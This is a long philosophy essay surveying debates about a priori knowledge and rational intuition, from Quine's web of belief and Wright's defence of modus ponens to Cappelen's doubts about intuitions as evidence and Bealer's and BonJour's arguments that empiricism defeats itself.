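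Empiricists also have to explain how we know logic. Replacing "vixens" with "female foxes" turns "all vixens are female" into a truth of logic, but this explains how we know that all vixens are female only if we already know some logic. Some empiricists therefore held that logic rests on conventions about words such as "if" and "all". Quine replied in 1936 that there are infinitely many logical truths, so the conventions would have to be general. Deriving a particular truth from a general convention already requires logic, because a person has to reason that every sentence of a certain form is true, that this sentence has that form, and that it is therefore true.

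The appeal to meaning works better for arithmetic, but only for part of it. If there are exactly seven apples and exactly five pears, and nothing is both, then there are exactly twelve things that are apples or pears. Logicians can state this using only words like "all", "not" and "identical", and it is a logical truth. But arithmetic also includes the claim that there are infinitely many numbers. Gottlob Frege tried to derive all of arithmetic from logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in Frege's axioms, which came from an assumption much like naive comprehension. Russell and Whitehead's repaired system assumed that there are infinitely many things, which hardly seems true in virtue of meaning.

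The colour example is the hardest of the three to explain without rational intuition. Suppose "red" means, in part, "not green". Then "green" cannot also mean, in part, "not red" without circularity. "Red" would presumably also have to exclude blue, turquoise and every other colour, so a child who had never heard of turquoise would not fully understand "red". People instead learn both words from samples, and no convention then settles whether a single surface could match both samples all over. Wittgenstein claimed in 1921 that calling one spot two colours at once was a hidden contradiction, but by 1929 he had given up trying to find the contradiction.

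The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another argument an empiricist could make. Philosophers are good at inventing counterexamples, yet none has managed to imagine a surface that is red and green all over. The best explanation may be that such a surface is impossible. This gives a person who knows about those failures some reason to believe it is impossible. However, people have often failed to imagine things that turned out to be possible, and a ten-year-old who has never heard of philosophers seems to have as good a reason as anyone to believe it.

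BonJour asks what justifies the moderate empiricist's own claim that all a priori justification is for analytic truths. No swap of synonyms turns that claim into a truth of logic. If she says that it is synthetic and that she has a priori justification for it, she has given a counterexample to it. She could support it by experience, by going through the propositions that people accept a priori and finding that all of them are analytic. But then she comes to the one about red and green, and she has to bet that somebody will eventually find the analysis that Wittgenstein could not. (Bealer goes further and charges that empiricism as a whole is incoherent.)

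### Quine's web of belief

Quine responded by giving up the notion of analyticity. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argued that philosophers could explain it only through notions such as synonymy, which needed explaining just as much. He wanted to do without any special foundation for logic or mathematics. Maddy quotes his view that we should describe reality "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy".

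In Quine's picture, our beliefs form a web that touches experience only at the edges. Suppose a physicist predicts that a pointer will read 5 and it reads 6. Her prediction depended on her theory, on assumptions about her equipment, and on some mathematics and logic. She can conclude that something is wrong, but she can't tell what from the reading alone. She will probably blame the equipment, or at worst the theory, because changing arithmetic would force changes almost everywhere else. On this view, logic and arithmetic are secure because so much depends on them, and they gain support whenever the science that uses them succeeds. But Quine also held that "no statement is immune to revision", and in 1969 Hilary Putnam proposed suspending, for quantum phenomena, the logical law that takes us from "A, and either B or C" to "either A and B, or A and C".

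Philosophers often take this revisability to show that nobody has a priori knowledge. *How Not to Reject the A Priori* sets out their argument, which is that no belief is immune to revision, but some beliefs would be if there were a priori knowledge. A moderate rationalist can deny the second premise, since she holds that a priori justification is defeasible. But she would be troubled by Quine's positive view that logic and mathematics get their support only from the success of science.

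Two litres of water mixed with two litres of alcohol make less than four litres of liquid. As Quine would expect, chemists conclude that volumes do not always add up when liquids mix, not that 2 + 2 is less than 4. But if failed predictions never count against arithmetic, it is hard to see why successful ones should count for it. Elliott Sober made this objection in 1993, arguing that rival scientific theories nearly always share the same arithmetic, so an experiment that favours one over another does not test the arithmetic. Maddy admires Quine's naturalism but is "uncomfortably at odds" with some of his doctrines, and has objected that mathematicians do not wait for physicists to find a use for a theorem before they accept it.

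Quine can point out that nobody has ever seen an exception to colour exclusion, but the proposition about red and green does not seem like a generalisation that has merely held up so far. Europeans had never seen a black swan before they reached Australia, yet they could imagine one. Wright (2021), in *Making Exceptions*, complains that a follower of Quine has to treat this sort of obviousness as "an anthropological quirk". He imagines someone who reflects for the first time on the inference from P to "P or Q" and finds it obviously valid. On Quine's view, her reflection has no bearing on whether she knows that the inference is valid.

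Michael Devitt is Quine's most persistent defender on this point. According to Jenkins (2014), in *What can we know a priori?*, Devitt both tries to remove the motive for believing in a priori knowledge and gives direct reasons against it. Quine's web of belief is supposed to remove the motive by showing how experience could support even mathematics. Devitt's main direct reason, which he repeats in *Intuitions* (2012), is that rationalists say only what a priori knowledge is not. This is no longer fair to Bealer or Chudnoff, who give detailed positive accounts, whether or not those accounts succeed.

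Devitt also thinks that all the intuitions philosophers rely on are quick judgements that draw on long experience. His example is a palaeontologist who sees a bit of white sticking out of grey rock and thinks "a pig's jawbone". She may be unable to explain how she knows, but we trust her because she has spent years looking at old bones. For logic, he compares us to a touch typist who, when asked which finger types "k", has to imagine typing it to notice that he uses the right middle finger. We likewise notice how we and other people reason, and so form a few opinions about what follows from what.

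The problem with the comparison is that people also regularly commit the fallacy of inferring P from Q and "if P, then Q". Observing how people reason will not show that modus ponens is valid and this inference is not. Devitt would say that the whole web of belief supports modus ponens, but that again raises the question of how experience could support it.

### Whether revising the web already needs logic

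An old worry about Quine is how scientists can be testing logic if they rely on it to test their theories. Wright introduces it with the example of an optometrist, who can test your eyes by asking you to read a chart but cannot use the same answers to test which letters are on the chart. Quine's followers reply with Otto Neurath's image of sailors who rebuild their boat at sea, standing on some planks while they replace others. Similarly, the optometrist can check the chart on another occasion. Wright accepts that this answers the simple version, and then develops a better version of the worry.

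Suppose a theory implies that a certain gas will glow when heated, but we heat the gas and it does not glow. Before we can blame the theory, the logic or the thermometer, we need to be justified in believing that the theory implies that the gas will glow. If it does not, nothing in the web of beliefs needs revising. But this may be the first time anyone has drawn that consequence, so our judgement that it follows has no record of success in science. If a record of success were the only kind of justification, we could never be justified in revising anything.

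Wright then asks what would happen if the scientist doubted modus ponens itself. Suppose she used modus ponens to show that her theory conflicts with her observations, and now wants to resolve the conflict by giving up modus ponens. Once she gives it up, she no longer has a reason to think there was a conflict.

Joshua Schechter suggested a way out. If a witness swears that he is unreliable, we can conclude that he is, because either he is reliable and what he says is true, or he is unreliable anyway. Perhaps results reached using modus ponens could show that it is unsound in the same way. Wright answers that the scientist's conflict depended on many assumptions besides modus ponens. If modus ponens is sound, the conflict shows only that one of those other assumptions is false, so she cannot argue that modus ponens is unsound whether or not we assume it is sound.

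Logicians can avoid the problem for most rules by writing the rule down as an axiom and testing it with a smaller logic that does not contain it. But even the smallest logic needs some way to apply a general statement to a particular case and to draw the conclusion of a conditional. Wright concludes that some version of modus ponens, perhaps a restricted one, must be exempt from empirical revision.

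This is a good reason to reject Quine's claim that all justification comes from success in science, though Wright himself points out that it does not directly support rationalism.

Devitt could reply that a scientist can reason well without first having a justified belief about the rules of reasoning, as a typist can type well without knowing which finger he uses. Devitt cites Lewis Carroll's fable of Achilles and the Tortoise, in which a reasoner who must accept a further premise before drawing each conclusion never draws any. That may well be right, but then good reasoning justifies the scientist's new judgement before it has any record of success, which Quine's account does not allow. These arguments do not protect arithmetic or the proposition about colours, since Wright exempts only a few rules of logic.

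### Studying knowledge in the way chemists study water

Hilary Kornblith is more concerned with judgements like the one about Smith and the ten coins than with logic. He argued in 1998 that philosophers should study knowledge and justice themselves rather than our concepts of them. Chemists found out what water is by collecting and analysing samples, and nobody could have discovered that it is H2O by reflecting on the word. In Kornblith's view, an intuition about Smith helps to pick out examples of knowledge, which philosophers must then investigate to find out what knowledge is. He draws on the work of biologists who attribute knowledge to animals to explain how they find food and avoid predators, and concludes that knowledge is true belief produced by a reliable process.

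Devitt describes the method in two stages. People who can recognise echidnas first pick some out, and zoologists then examine those animals to find what they have in common. A person may be good at recognising echidnas but have few correct opinions about them, so her judgement that an animal is an echidna deserves more trust than her theories about echidnas. Devitt thinks philosophers are as expert as anyone at recognising knowledge.

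Rationalists reply that "knowledge" may work less like "water" than like "cube". If we discovered that every cube anyone had ever handled was made of salt, we would not conclude that to be a cube is to be made of salt, because a wooden cube would still be a cube. By contrast, a liquid that looked and tasted like water but had a different chemical composition would not be water. If neuroscientists found a brain process common to everybody who knows anything, and we then met creatures without brains like ours who could prove theorems and find their way home, we would surely not deny that they knew things. In this respect knowledge seems more like a cube, and justice even more so.

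Kornblith thinks cases of knowledge are united by reliability and its role in behaviour, so he does not need to find a common process in the brain, and the example of the cube does not refute him. But it raises a problem for his analogy, because we need some reason to treat "knowledge" as a word for whatever the samples have in common. The usual reason for treating "water" that way is our verdict about the imaginary liquid, which looks like an intuition.

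### Jenkins and concepts that fit the world

Carrie Jenkins tries to keep a priori knowledge while giving experience a larger part in it. In *Grounding Concepts* (2008), she compares our concepts to a map. A person with an accurate map of a town can learn from it that the library is north of the station, without walking there. Jenkins thinks that experience shapes our concepts to fit the structure of the world, and that we can then learn about the world by examining them. Someone whose concepts of 7, 5, 12 and addition fit the world can find out by reflection that 7 + 5 = 12. This knowledge is a priori because it requires no further observations, but it still depends on the senses because experience shaped the concepts.

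Jenkins's account is well suited to colour exclusion, which moderate empiricists struggled to explain. We acquire the concepts of red and green by seeing coloured things, and these concepts may retain something about how colours exclude one another, even though neither is defined in terms of the other.

One objection is that this account does not distinguish what belongs to a concept from what happened to accompany it. A European who had seen only white swans might have formed a concept of a swan that included whiteness, and reflecting on it would have misled her. Jenkins can say that such a concept does not fit the world, but the European could not have discovered this by reflection. A critic may also ask why anyone should trust the map. If a person trusts it because of her past experience, her knowledge begins to look empirical. If she has no reason to trust it, she seems to be relying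 on a map she found in the street that happens to be accurate. Jenkins answers that the fit is no accident, because experience produced it. That helps with the worry about accidental accuracy, but it does not explain why some truths seem necessary. Seeing many red and green things can shape a concept to fit how colours are, but it is not clear how it could show that they *must* be that way.

### Williamson on ordinary judgement

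Williamson thinks that philosophers have invented a problem by asking how intuitions can be evidence. In his view, a reader of Gettier has evidence in the fact that Smith does not know. She learned that fact with the same ability she uses to decide whether her neighbour knows what time the shops close, and the only difference is that Smith is imaginary.

Williamson thinks that much a priori knowledge also comes from ordinary skills, which we use in imagination. In his example, as reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman has learned to judge distances by eye in inches and, separately, in centimetres, but not to convert between them. She pictures two marks nine inches apart and judges that they would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. She also judges that they would be further apart than the front and back legs of an ant, though she has never measured an ant. Philosophers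 would traditionally call her belief about centimetres a priori and her belief about ants empirical. She reached both in the same way, using skills trained by experience, so Williamson concludes that the traditional distinction does not matter much.

The two examples are clever, but they differ because films about giant ants make sense, whereas nobody could make a film in which nine inches was less than nineteen centimetres. The woman could also have multiplied 9 by 2.54 and got 22.86 without picturing anything. Similarly, someone who tries and fails to picture a surface that is red and green all over uses her imagination, but she seems to learn more than that she cannot picture it.

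Williamson also gives an account of the reasoning in a Gettier case. The reader judges that the story could happen, and that if it did, somebody would have a justified true belief without knowledge. Anna-Sara Malmgren objects that a short story leaves out many details. In one story, Smith's colleague Nogot drives a Ford and has shown him the papers, so Smith believes that somebody in his office owns a Ford. Nogot does not own the car, but another colleague, Havit, owns a Ford. If the story had happened, Smith might also have had good evidence that Havit owned one. In that case Smith would have known that somebody in his office owned a Ford, and Williamson's second judgement would be false. The story would still show that justified true belief without knowledge is possible. Malmgren's objection works against Williamson's account of the reasoning, but it leaves open whether the reader is exercising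 an ordinary capacity for judgement.

In *Reply to Dennett, Knobe, Kuznetsov, and Stoljar on philosophical methodology*, Williamson complains that the word "intuition" is nearly useless for picking out a special class of judgements. Psychologists apply it to judgements that do not rest on conscious reasoning, and "most human judgments are in the disputed territory". He therefore warns that doubts about intuition will spread to judgement in general. A rationalist like Bealer can accept the point about the word, since he defines a narrower class that includes only what seems necessarily true.

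### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

In *Précis of Philosophy without Intuitions*, Herman Cappelen summarises his book, which denies that philosophers characteristically use intuitions as evidence. He thinks a claim about what philosophers do needs empirical support, and he is amazed at how little anyone had offered for this one. Boghossian, in *Philosophy Without Intuitions?*, points out that Cappelen's thesis is limited, since it does not deny that intuitions exist or say that philosophers ought not to rely on them.

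Cappelen searched famous texts for three signs of reliance on intuition: judgements with a special feel, judgements that the author treated as needing no support, and judgements that rested on conceptual competence alone. He found none, and he thinks that what others call intuitions are things readers already know but have never put into words. For example, you have probably never wondered whether more than 32,184 people live in Belgium, but you know that they do. Saul Kripke observes that a man who can say only that Feynman is "a physicist or something" still uses the name to refer to Feynman. Cappelen thinks that readers agree because they know a great deal about how people use names, and can often give scraps of argument if pressed.

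Max Deutsch puts more weight on explicit argument. Gettier calls it "clear" that Smith does not know, but he immediately supports this by pointing out that the coins that make Smith's belief true are not the ones Smith counted. According to Deutsch, this argument is what should persuade us.

Gettier does give that reason. But it supports his verdict only if a belief true by that sort of luck is not knowledge, and he does not argue for this. Most readers accept it because they find it obvious in cases like Smith's. Cappelen would say they know it tacitly, from long experience of who knows what. This explanation is plausible for judgements about names, and perhaps about knowledge, but much less so for those about modus ponens or colours. Cappelen says he has no general account of what justifies such judgements and does not think there should be one.

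Bengson replied with Kripke's remark that a thing's having intuitive content is "very heavy evidence in favor of anything". Cappelen points out that Kripke has just denied that a certain notion "means nothing to the ordinary man", so he may only be saying that if ordinary people find a notion meaningful, it probably is. The context supports this reading, but "in favor of anything" does not fit it well, as Cappelen half admits. Other texts are harder for Cappelen to explain. In 1982 Frank Jackson described Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. He wrote that it seems "just obvious" that she will learn something when she is let out. He used this as a premise against physicalism without first arguing for it.

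Bengson also points out that a philosopher can have both an argument and an intuition for the same claim, so finding an argument in the text does not rule out an intuition. Cappelen agrees that this is possible but asks for evidence that the intuition plays any role. Chalmers (2014), in *Intuitions in philosophy*, doubts that Cappelen's three signs capture what most philosophers mean by an intuition. The reviewer of *Philosophy Without Intuitions* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews wishes that Cappelen had tried harder to work out for himself what someone might reasonably mean by relying on intuitions. Cappelen expected this kind of complaint, and replies that critics who weaken the notion enough will be left with something nobody could detect.

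Climenhaga observes that philosophers work hard to explain away inconvenient intuitions, and this is some evidence of the kind Cappelen wants. Cappelen calls this work a waste of time caused by false beliefs about philosophical method, but even if he is right, it can still show how philosophers treat their intuitions. Andow (2021) offers Cappelen's side a better reply: such practices may serve to explain things rather than to supply evidence.

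### Molyneux's arguments

In 2014, Bernard Molyneux published three further arguments that philosophers do not treat intuitions as evidence for what is intuited. Andow (2017) answers each of them in *A Partial Defence of Descriptive Evidentialism About Intuitions*.

Molyneux considers the principle that a thing is possible only if its opposite is not necessary. If a Platonist says that we remember this from before birth rather than intuit it, or an empiricist says that we learned it from experience, philosophers do not become less confident of it. Molyneux concludes that their confidence never came from intuition. Andow replies that they stay confident because they do not believe the Platonist or the empiricist. The principle is also an unusual example, because when philosophers make judgements about particular cases, they often ask their students or audiences whether a claim is intuitive,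 and give it less weight if it is not.

Another argument starts from noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes and are neither true nor false. Judith Thomson imagined a woman who wakes up connected to a sick violinist. The violinist will die if she disconnects herself. A noncognitivist can ask whether you feel like booing the woman for disconnecting herself and, if you don't, invite you not to boo abortion either. The noncognitivist seems to be using your intuition just as anyone else would, but she cannot be using it as evidence, because there can be evidence only for something that could be true. Andow answers that if noncognitivism is false, the noncognitivist is using the intuition as evidence without realising it. This is consistent, but it means we cannot describe how moral philosophers argue until we have settled what moral judgements are. Andow admits that his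 side needs to say more here.

Molyneux also notes that nobody tries to solve the problem of induction by saying that induction is intuitively reasonable. If intuitions were evidence, he argues, this one should have settled the matter long ago. Andow replies, convincingly, that a philosopher arguing with an imaginary sceptic cannot assume that the sceptic shares her intuitions, even if she thinks they are excellent evidence. People who argue with flat-earthers also hold back evidence they trust, because their opponents would not accept it.

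More recently, Herok (2023), in *Intuitions are never used as evidence in ethics*, has argued that moral philosophers do not use intuitions as evidence. Robert Nozick asked whether we would plug ourselves into a machine that could give us any experiences we liked. Herok allows that people's reluctance may be evidence about what motivates them, but he denies that moral philosophers use the intuition that we should not plug in as evidence that we should not. He also distinguishes what convinces an author from what she offers her readers. The philosopher William Lycan, for example, has admitted that he would not bet ten dollars on doctrines that he defends in print.

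Herok may be right about what appears in print, but a moderate rationalist who accepts Pust's account does not need to report her intuition there, because the intuition justifies her premise without being a premise itself.

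## Whether rejecting intuition undermines itself

A radical empiricist presumably thinks she has good reason to be one. By her own account, that reason has to come from experience or observation, but it is hard to say what observation could show that only observation supplies evidence. Several rationalists have tried to use this difficulty to refute radical empiricism.

Some rationalists accuse empiricists of holding a self-defeating view, meaning one that nobody would be justified in believing if it were true. The simplest example is the view that nobody is justified in believing anything. It is consistent and might even be true, but nobody could reasonably hold it. Silva (2015), in *Epistemically Self-defeating Arguments and Skepticism about Intuition*, applies the same idea to arguments. An argument is self-defeating for a person if the truth of its conclusion, or her believing it, would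 remove her justification for one of its premises. This can vary from person to person. If Silva argued that Silva is not justified in believing anything, the argument would be self-defeating for him but not for his readers.

### Bealer's target

In the opening part of Bealer and Strawson's *The Incoherence of Empiricism* (1992), Bealer attacks a view that he attributes to Quine and that combines three principles:

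1. Empiricism: everything that counts as prima facie evidence for a person comes from her experiences or observations.
2. Holism: a theory is justified for someone exactly when it is the simplest overall theory that explains all or most of her prima facie evidence, or is part of that theory.
3. Naturalism: for experiences and observations, the simplest overall theory is natural science, plus whatever logic and mathematics natural science needs.

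Bealer admits that Quine sometimes defended his own set theories by appealing to intuition, so the principles may not capture everything Quine thought. Bealer finds holism and naturalism plausible, but wants to show that the principle of empiricism must be rejected. He would replace it with the principle that a person's evidence consists of her experiences and her intuitions.

### Starting points

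To apply these principles, an empiricist has to decide what counts as an observation, a theory, an explanation or a logical truth. Bealer calls such classifications starting points. Why, for example, does seeing a pointer count as observing it, while remembering it does not? He thinks empiricists settle these questions by intuition, and so use as evidence something that they say is not evidence. An empiricist can answer that intuitions only helped her to think of her theory and play no part in justifying it. Bealer replies with a dilemma:

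1. Intuitions about starting points are either reliable or unreliable.
2. If they are unreliable, the theory that results from them is unreliable too, and the empiricist has no way to find the mistakes.
3. If they are reliable, whatever makes them reliable also makes our intuitions about evidence reliable.
4. We have many intuitions that particular intuitions are evidence.
5. So either the empiricist's theory is unreliable, or intuitions are evidence and her theory wrongly leaves them out. In neither case is she justified in accepting it.

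People can often correct unreliable judgements. A man with astigmatism misjudges shapes and lengths by eye, but he can discover this using his other senses and the rest of his vision. But Bealer thinks that someone with poor judgement about what an observation is, or what makes an argument valid, has nothing reliable to check that judgement against.

*Bursting Bealer's Bubble* (2004) charges that this argument begs the question against Quine by assuming foundationalism, the view that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs and that the rest depend on them. A follower of Quine would say that our ideas about observation belong to the web of belief like everything else, and that scientists revise them as they learn how eyes and instruments work. Bealer can accept this as long as most of the judgements scientists start with are sound, but the empiricist can also agree that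 they are sound.

The weaker step is the one from reliable intuitions about starting points to reliable intuitions about evidence. People might be good at telling observations from theories but bad at saying what counts as evidence, though the two tasks are similar. Casullo (2012), in *Intuition, Thought Experiments, and the A Priori*, also doubts that we have the intuitions Bealer needs. Even if philosophers habitually treat intuitions as evidence, it may not seem to them, on reflection, that intuitions are evidence. Many empiricists report that intuition seems mysterious to them.

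Casullo mainly objects that Bealer has not shown that intuitions are *a priori* evidence. Bealer distinguishes rational intuitions from physical ones only by their appearance of necessity. It seems to Gettier's reader that Smith does not know, but Bealer has not established that it also seems to the reader that Smith *could not* know. Even if it does, the appearance of necessity does not reveal which mental process produced the intuition, or whether that process drew on the reader's past experience. Until someone shows that it did not, an empiricist can consistently use intuitions.

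According to Casullo, Kornblith holds that empiricists never had to deny that intuitions are evidence. In Kornblith's view, some cases of knowledge are so obvious that our judgements about them seem a priori, but background beliefs have shaped those judgements without our noticing. He calls the judgements "corrigible and theory-mediated". He can therefore accept Bealer's conclusion that intuitions are evidence, and treat them as the same kind of evidence as a birdwatcher's quick identification.

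Casullo calls this reply inconclusive. Frege gave up naive comprehension because of Russell's contradiction, so a belief can be open to correction without being empirical. Casullo agrees that if empirical background beliefs shape an intuition, the resulting justification is probably empirical too. But neither Kornblith nor Bealer can discover by introspection whether such beliefs shape intuitions, and both would need evidence from psychology.

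Casullo is right that Kornblith has not shown that intuitions are empirical. But to answer a charge of incoherence, Kornblith needs only a consistent account of how an empiricist can use intuitions, and he has one.

### Norms of evidence

Bealer's argument from epistemic norms starts from the ordinary practice of justifying beliefs, which counts intuitions as evidence along with experience, memory and testimony. Anyone who arbitrarily drops one of these sources ends up with theories she is not justified in accepting. Bealer argues that empiricists drop intuition arbitrarily, and he concludes that empiricism is not justified.

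He compares empiricism with "visualism", the view that only visual experience is evidence. This view would not justify anyone in ignoring what they hear and touch. Producing a theory that implies its own justification would not help the visualist, since anybody can do that. *A Rationalist Account of Intuitions (Pt. 1)* (2007), a Harvard course handout, gives the example of a theory called Bob, which claims that only visual experience is evidence and that Bob is justified.

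The empiricist therefore has to find something wrong with intuition by the ordinary standards we use to reject other sources. We reject tea-leaf reading because one person's readings conflict with each other and with other people's, and because the predictions fail. Bealer thinks intuitions about particular cases do much better. A person's intuitions are mostly consistent, other people share the elementary ones, and observation seldom contradicts them because intuition and observation are mostly about different things.

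When intuitions conflict, we can often reconcile them by describing them more carefully. There seem to be fewer odd numbers than whole numbers, because the even ones are missing. But there seem to be just as many, because we can pair 1 with 1, 3 with 2, 5 with 3, and so on. Both intuitions are correct once we distinguish two senses of "fewer". In one sense, a first collection has fewer members than a second if it is only part of the second. In the other sense, the first has fewer if its members cannot be paired one-to-one with all the members of the second.

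Observations need the same treatment. A man at a shooting range reports that his friend hit the bull's-eye, then finds that the friend is holding an electronic toy wired to the bell. He still trusts observation, but now reports more cautiously that his friend pointed something that looked like a gun, that there was a loud crack, and that the bell rang.

Another way to challenge a source is to build the best theory we can without it and see whether that theory implies that the source is reliable. Suppose people have come to treat a political leader's pronouncements as evidence, and the leader is careful never to say anything testable. A theory based on their other evidence would give them no reason to think the leader reliable, so they should stop relying on the pronouncements. An empiricist would like to dispose of intuition in the same way. But a visualist could use this method to dispose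 of touch, so it must be restricted. Bealer says we may use it only against a source that is intuitively less basic than the ones we keep. The leader's pronouncements seem less basic than our senses, but touch seems as basic as sight, and intuition seems as basic as experience.

Casullo objects that this restriction could protect the leader too. Suppose the followers find it intuitive that the leader's pronouncements are as basic as anything they see. Under Bealer's rule, they may not use their other evidence to challenge the leader. They and their opponents reach a stalemate like the one Bealer said empiricists and visualists would reach if each side appealed only to its own theory. Casullo adds that philosophers do not consult intuitions about basicness when they argue about whether testimony is a basic source. Instead, they compare testimony with perception and ask how small children could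 learn from their parents if testimony were not basic.

This objection is serious, because Bealer uses intuition to settle whether intuition can be challenged. He is still right that an empiricist needs a reason for treating intuition differently from touch. Some empiricists think they have one, since we know a good deal about how touch puts us in contact with objects and very little about how intuition could do anything similar.

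Bealer tries to strengthen the argument by asking how an empiricist could remove the doubt that her departure from ordinary practice creates. She cannot appeal to theories that rest partly on intuition, because she does not regard them as justified. If she appeals to theories she reached by her own method, she relies on the method in doubt. But this reasoning assumes that her departure is arbitrary, so it will not worry an empiricist who thinks she has good reasons for it.

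### The words the empiricist uses

Bealer's argument from terms of epistemic appraisal, which develops an idea of the philosopher George Myro, concerns the vocabulary of the three principles:

1. If the principles are true, a theory is justified only if it belongs to the natural sciences in their simplest formulation.
2. That formulation does not contain words such as "justified", "simplest" and "evidence", or any means of defining them.
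3. The principles contain those words.
4. So if the principles are true, nobody is justified in believing them.

The claim that science lacks these words relies on arguments by Quine's followers. They hold that scientists can explain every observation without making claims about necessity, possibility or meaning, and they conclude that no such claim is justified. Bealer points out that this conclusion also rules out definitions. An empiricist who wanted to define "justified" in scientific language would have to say that one expression defines another, and her science excludes such statements.

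Bealer thinks the empiricist's most promising reply is to replace "justified" with J, a complicated description of people's behaviour and physiology, and to replace "evidence" and "simplest" with other descriptions. The sciences might then imply a version of the three principles in the new vocabulary. But the empiricist would still have to explain why that version has anything to do with justification. She cannot say that J means roughly what "justified" means, because she has excluded claims about meaning. If she introduces a substitute for "means", the same problem arises for that substitute.

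Eventually the empiricist has to add a sentence in ordinary language connecting her substitutes to the words they replace, and no observation gives her a reason to add it. Bealer notes that a logician could construct infinitely many rival sentences. For any claim, however absurd, one of them would make that claim count as justified. The empiricist's evidence gives her no reason to prefer her own sentence to these rivals.

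Bealer makes a similar charge against the philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen. As Bealer reads him, van Fraassen holds that we should believe only what good theories imply about observable things. That doctrine is not about observable things, so by its own standard van Fraassen should not believe it. He could reply that it applies only to scientific theories, but then he would need another account of what makes a philosophical theory worth believing.

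If we accept the strict Quinean picture of science, the argument is hard to resist. But Casullo says that most present-day empiricists reject that picture. They think scientists should decide whether science needs claims about meaning, and a linguist's best explanation of what people say may well mention what their words mean. The Harvard handout raises a similar doubt about whether the argument applies to empiricists who accept that words can be synonyms. Bealer, however, suggested that the argument would work against a wider range of empirical theories, and in *A priori knowledge and the scope of philosophy* (1996) he directs the charge of self-defeat at radical empiricism in general.

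The more relaxed empiricists still face part of the problem. A psychologist may need the word "evidence" to describe how people reason, but the principle of empiricism is a claim about what really is evidence, whatever people think. It is not clear how observation could support such a claim. Kornblith's proposal to investigate knowledge as chemists investigate water is one attempt to explain how it could.

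Bealer thinks his own view avoids self-defeat. The natural sciences do not explain most of our intuitions about necessity or higher mathematics, so the simplest theory of our experiences and intuitions together will include mathematics, logic and philosophy. That theory can therefore include principles about justification, so his view can be justified by its own standard. This is an advantage over the Quinean view, but Bob has the same advantage.

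### BonJour's argument from inference

BonJour has a different argument that empiricism leads to scepticism. He assumes that experience directly justifies only beliefs about particular things at particular places and times. Suppose a woman sees that the street is wet and concludes that it rained overnight. She did not observe the rain, so she needs a reason to think that a wet street indicates rain. She may remember other rainy nights that left the street wet, but then she needs a reason to think those nights are a guide to this one. BonJour argues that experience cannot supply all of this reason, because her conclusion goes beyond anything she has experienced. Either she has an a priori reason to trust the inference, or she is not justified in believing anything she has not directly observed.

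Casullo (2000), in *The Coherence of Empiricism*, replies that the argument "proves too much", since an empiricist could use it against rationalism. Suppose that rational insight directly justifies some beliefs. To reach any further belief, a person needs a principle of inference, and the insights she started from cannot justify that principle. So, by BonJour's reasoning, she needs experience to justify it. A rationalist would answer that another insight, into the principle itself, justifies it. But an empiricist can likewise say that another experience justifies the woman's principle about wet streets.

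BonJour therefore has to show that no experience could directly justify a principle of inference. His reason seems to be that principles are general, whereas we experience only particular things. We see red things and green things, but BonJour says that in thought we can grasp redness and greenness themselves, and so recognise that nothing could have both colours all over. Casullo argues that BonJour never explains how we do this. BonJour's account explains at most how a thought can be about triangular things, not how it can be about triangularity. If thinking about particular red and green things is enough to justify the general principle, a rationalist has to say why seeing them is not enough.

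A rationalist who thinks that intuitions are seemings can reply that what seems true in an intuition is already general. It seems to a person that *nothing* can be red and green all over, whereas nobody has a visual experience of the fact that nothing is both colours. On this account, she does not need a special grasp of redness for her intuition to support a general belief. BonJour could not easily use this reply after 2001, when he denied that apparent insights are appearances *that* something is the case.

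BonJour's argument also assumes that the woman is justified only if she has a reason to think her inference is likely to lead to the truth. Externalists reject this assumption because they hold that a person's justification can depend on facts she is unaware of. They can say that she is justified as long as her way of reasoning is reliable. BonJour objects that we would then still have no reason to think that any of our beliefs are true. But when someone asks him for a reason to think that apparent insights are usually true, he answers that an insight is an excellent reason in its own right.

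BonJour asks Quine's followers why a simpler and more coherent system of beliefs should be more likely to be true. Casullo thinks they can answer him in the same way, by saying that a belief's place in such a system is also an excellent reason to accept it in its own right.

BonJour has a good case against someone who both insists on a reason for every inference and accepts only particular observations as reasons, but few empiricists hold both views.

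### Arguments that depend on intuition

A critic's argument against intuition needs a premise about what justification requires and another that intuitions don't meet that requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pust holds that the critic must justify both premises without relying on the intuitions under attack, and that there must be no good reason to think the premises fail the critic's own requirement.

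Pust attacks the principle that, apart from facts about her own judgements, a person is justified in believing only what helps to explain why she makes those judgements. A critic might use this principle against moral intuitions by arguing that we can explain why people judge torture to be wrong without assuming that it is wrong. But the principle itself does not seem to help explain anybody's judgements either, so if it is true, nobody is justified in believing it.

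An argument that breaks Pust's rule may still have true premises and a true conclusion, but the critic cannot offer it as a reason for accepting the conclusion. The rule does allow limited attacks, such as using intuitions about justification to reject intuitions about personal identity, because the critic does not rely on anything she rejects. Silva warns, though, that the critic's grounds for rejecting some intuitions may also apply to the ones she relies on. If widespread disagreement discredits moral intuitions, for example, it may also discredit intuitions about justification.

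Kornblith would question whether the rule causes critics much trouble. If we can learn what justification requires by studying how people and animals gain knowledge, a critic's premises do not have to rest on rational intuition. Pust thinks they must, because he sees no other source for claims about justification.

Some critics try to get round the rule by accepting for the sake of argument that intuition is evidence, then trying to show that the rationalist's own intuitions together imply that it is worthless. One of the two answers in the Stanford Encyclopedia is that the critic still needs some justification for the rules of inference in her refutation. This is not very convincing, because she can borrow those rules from the rationalist too, and he would still have to explain why his own commitments lead to such a result.

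The other answer is that the critic is likely to end up with no justified theory of knowledge. This would not bother a general sceptic, but the usual opponent of intuition thinks highly of empirical science and wants to explain why it deserves more trust than intuition does.

### When the critic's premise is unreliability

Silva argues that showing an argument against intuition to be self-defeating may not be enough to defend intuition. He considers the argument that a source justifies beliefs only if it is reliable, intuition is not reliable, and so intuition does not justify beliefs. Suppose a rationalist shows that only intuition supports the premise about reliability. Then the argument is self-defeating, and the critic is not justified in believing its conclusion.

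But the rationalist wanted to be justified in believing that intuition *does* justify beliefs, and he is not if there is good reason to think that intuition is unreliable. Such a reason is an undercutting defeater, a reason to think that the ground of a belief does not support it. Good evidence that intuition is unreliable would defeat every belief that rests on intuition alone, just as good evidence of a deceiving demon would defeat beliefs based on sight. This argument does not assume that all justification requires reliability.

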